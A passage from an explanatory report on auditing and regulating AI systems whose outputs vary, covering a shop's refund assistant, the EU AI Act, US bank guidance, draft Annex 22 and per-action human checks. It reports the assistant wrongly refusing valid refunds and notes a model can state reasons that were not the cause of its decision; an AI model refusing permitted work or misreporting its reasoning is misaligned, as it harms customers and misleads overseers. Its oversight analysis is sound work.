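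To settle whether a refusal was wrong, someone has to read the request and the order and apply the policy. Explaining why it happened takes more work. For the customer in Spain, the reruns suggested that the date format was the cause, yet the assistant refused the unchanged request only nine times in 20. A truthful explanation therefore has to include both the date format, which made a wrong refusal more likely, and chance, which determined whether this customer got one. The assistant's account of its reasons is weaker evidence than the reruns, because a model can give a reason that was not the cause of its decision.

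The shop should correct the decision by hand, compensate the customer for any loss the delay caused, and look for other customers who wrote their dates the same way. Running the request again is not a proper remedy, because the customer might get the refund only by luck, and people with invalid claims could also keep trying until they succeeded.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right of this kind. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The article does not give them a right to a different decision. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, but would probably not cover a shop's refunds.

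### Accepting statistical evidence

Institutions have responded in four ways to systems whose outputs nobody can reliably reproduce. The most permissive response is to accept a measured failure rate. Its supporters can point out that nobody can rerun a human clerk's decision either. If the shop's staff used to wrongly refuse 2% of requests, and the assistant wrongly refuses fewer than 1%, customers are better off on average, whatever the reason for any one mistake.

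American bank regulators use this kind of evidence for conventional models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It divides model validation into a review of the model's design, monitoring in use, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world, such as whether borrowers repaid. Outcomes analysis is a harder test than grading against a policy, because a loan can comply with every rule and the borrower can still default.

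The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It does not ban banks from using such systems, but banks must work out suitable controls themselves. The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two agencies, announced a plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

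Statistical evidence is weakest for harms that are both rare and severe. The shop would need about 360,000 clean outcomes to support its limit on leaked addresses, and several customers may have had their addresses leaked before it collected that many.

### Requiring a record of each decision

A regulator can require records that show what the system did and who approved it. The records do not need to be complete enough for a replay. They help the individual customer and let an investigator trace a failure to its cause.

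The AI Act follows this approach for high-risk systems. Verma and colleagues list its duties to manage risks, keep technical documentation and archive logs. The system must record events automatically throughout its life, and the companies that supply and use it must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a person complains after eight months, the logs may therefore be gone, unless another law requires companies to keep them longer.

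The Act also requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs after its release. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. As with failures found by searching, an auditor cannot calculate a failure rate from these reports without a count of how many times the system was used.

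The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy that cites the European Commission's help desk, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the OCC published a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners assessing a bank's generative AI and agents. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists, among other considerations, records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and procedures to suspend the system or reverse the harm. The framework creates no new requirements, but examiners' questions can influence a bank without a formal rule. In October, the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported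 that US regulators were already asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions.

### Excluding nondeterministic models

European medicines regulators have proposed a stricter rule for factories. Under the draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, if a model might produce different outputs from identical inputs, manufacturers should not use it for critical work, which means work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from such work. In other work, manufacturers may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

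A model that always gives the same output for the same input is easier to test, because one run of each case is enough to show whether the model fails it. The manufacturer still has to test many different cases. The draft calls for enough test data to cover every subgroup with adequate statistical confidence. It also calls for the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

But a language model on a deterministic server can be just as repeatable, and the small Llama model gave the same answers every time while approving all 32 credit applicants. The harm that mistakes can cause is a better reason for exclusion. A factory may not notice a defective batch until patients have taken the medicine, and nobody can list every input that a language model might receive. It is reasonable to exclude the system where failures are hard to detect, impossible to undo and too rare to measure.

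The rule may not be adopted in this form. Regulators consulted on the draft from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. PharmTech (2026) describes strong opposition from industry. At the end of June 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on whether guardrails and human oversight could make such models acceptable. The agenda in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* also covered whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards would be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The annex was still a draft in November.

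### Checking each action before it takes effect

The fourth approach does not try to certify the system at all. A person or a program examines each consequential action and can stop it. Khurdi recommended this for agents that make irreversible changes. If a share *p* of the proposed actions are harmful, and the check catches a share *s* of these, the rate of harm that remains is

*p*(1 − *s*)

With 1% harmful actions and a check that catches 90% of them, one action in 1,000 still does harm.

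The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this approach in a warning letter to a drug manufacturer in April 2026. The firm had told inspectors that it used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the FDA replied that an authorised member of the quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The article raises the question of how much review is enough, and suggests that a firm might review less as the tool proves more reliable. A firm would then need statistical evidence of the tool's reliability to decide how much to review, even though review was supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

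If a person needs two minutes to check each of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, checking them all takes 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. Checking only the 5% with the most money at stake takes about 17 hours. The shop also has to decide what counts as an action, because staff who check payments but not refusals will never see a wrong refusal.

People who check one output at a time can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of production problems. Quality staff approved each rating, and every one looked plausible. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile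 products, but this site did packaging. It gave low or medium ratings when it did not find words such as "sterile", even though some of the problems should have been rated high.

Draft Annex 22 partly addresses this weakness. A manufacturer that relies on a human reviewer may test the model less, but must then monitor the reviewer's consistency as it would in any other manual process. It can do this by planting errors. If reviewers of the refund assistant approve 30 of 100 invented payments to the wrong customer, the shop knows that *s* is about 70%, not the 90% it had assumed.

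The shop can use different approaches for different problems. It can measure wrong refusals, which are common and reversible, and keep records so that customers can appeal. It can have a person approve large payments, and use ordinary code to block messages that contain another customer's address.

### Who sets the standards, and whether auditors can keep up

Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a leading AI model requires. Manheim and colleagues want an independent board to set one, as such boards do in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. They think standards that industry writes for itself lack credibility, and they expect fixed rules to go out of date. Within a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT turned models that had only produced text into simple agents, a use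 that developers' internal audits had not tested for. A fixed test can also leak to the company being audited.

The board that Manheim and colleagues propose would rely less on standard procedures and more on auditors with the authority to examine a company's process and safety culture. This would adapt better to new systems, but readers couldn't compare the opinions if each auditor chose a different method. Industry could also influence the board, a risk for which Manheim and colleagues cite drug regulation as a warning. It would be sensible to fix the form of the opinion and let the tests change, because an auditor will still need to state the version, period, sample and bound when today's tests are obsolete.

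The independence of the auditors is also in dispute. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo fears that evaluators who work and socialise with the staff will find it hard to criticise them, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic would keep the right to remove sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects politics and commerce to decide where that line is drawn. An auditor who accepts these terms should at least state in the opinion where the company removed information and whether the conclusion depends on it.

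Whether auditors can keep pace with new releases depends largely on how rare the failure is. If two people each spend five minutes on every one of the 628 decisions in the invented opinion, the grading takes about 105 hours. The four releases of Claude Opus that Han compared came about two months apart, so a small team could finish such an audit before the next release. For leaked addresses, the shop would need 360,000 outcomes, and at five minutes each, one person would take about 30,000 hours to grade them, or more than 15 years of full-time work. An AI grader could do it faster, but someone would have to audit the grader. Chiodo adds that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and there are not enough qualified people.
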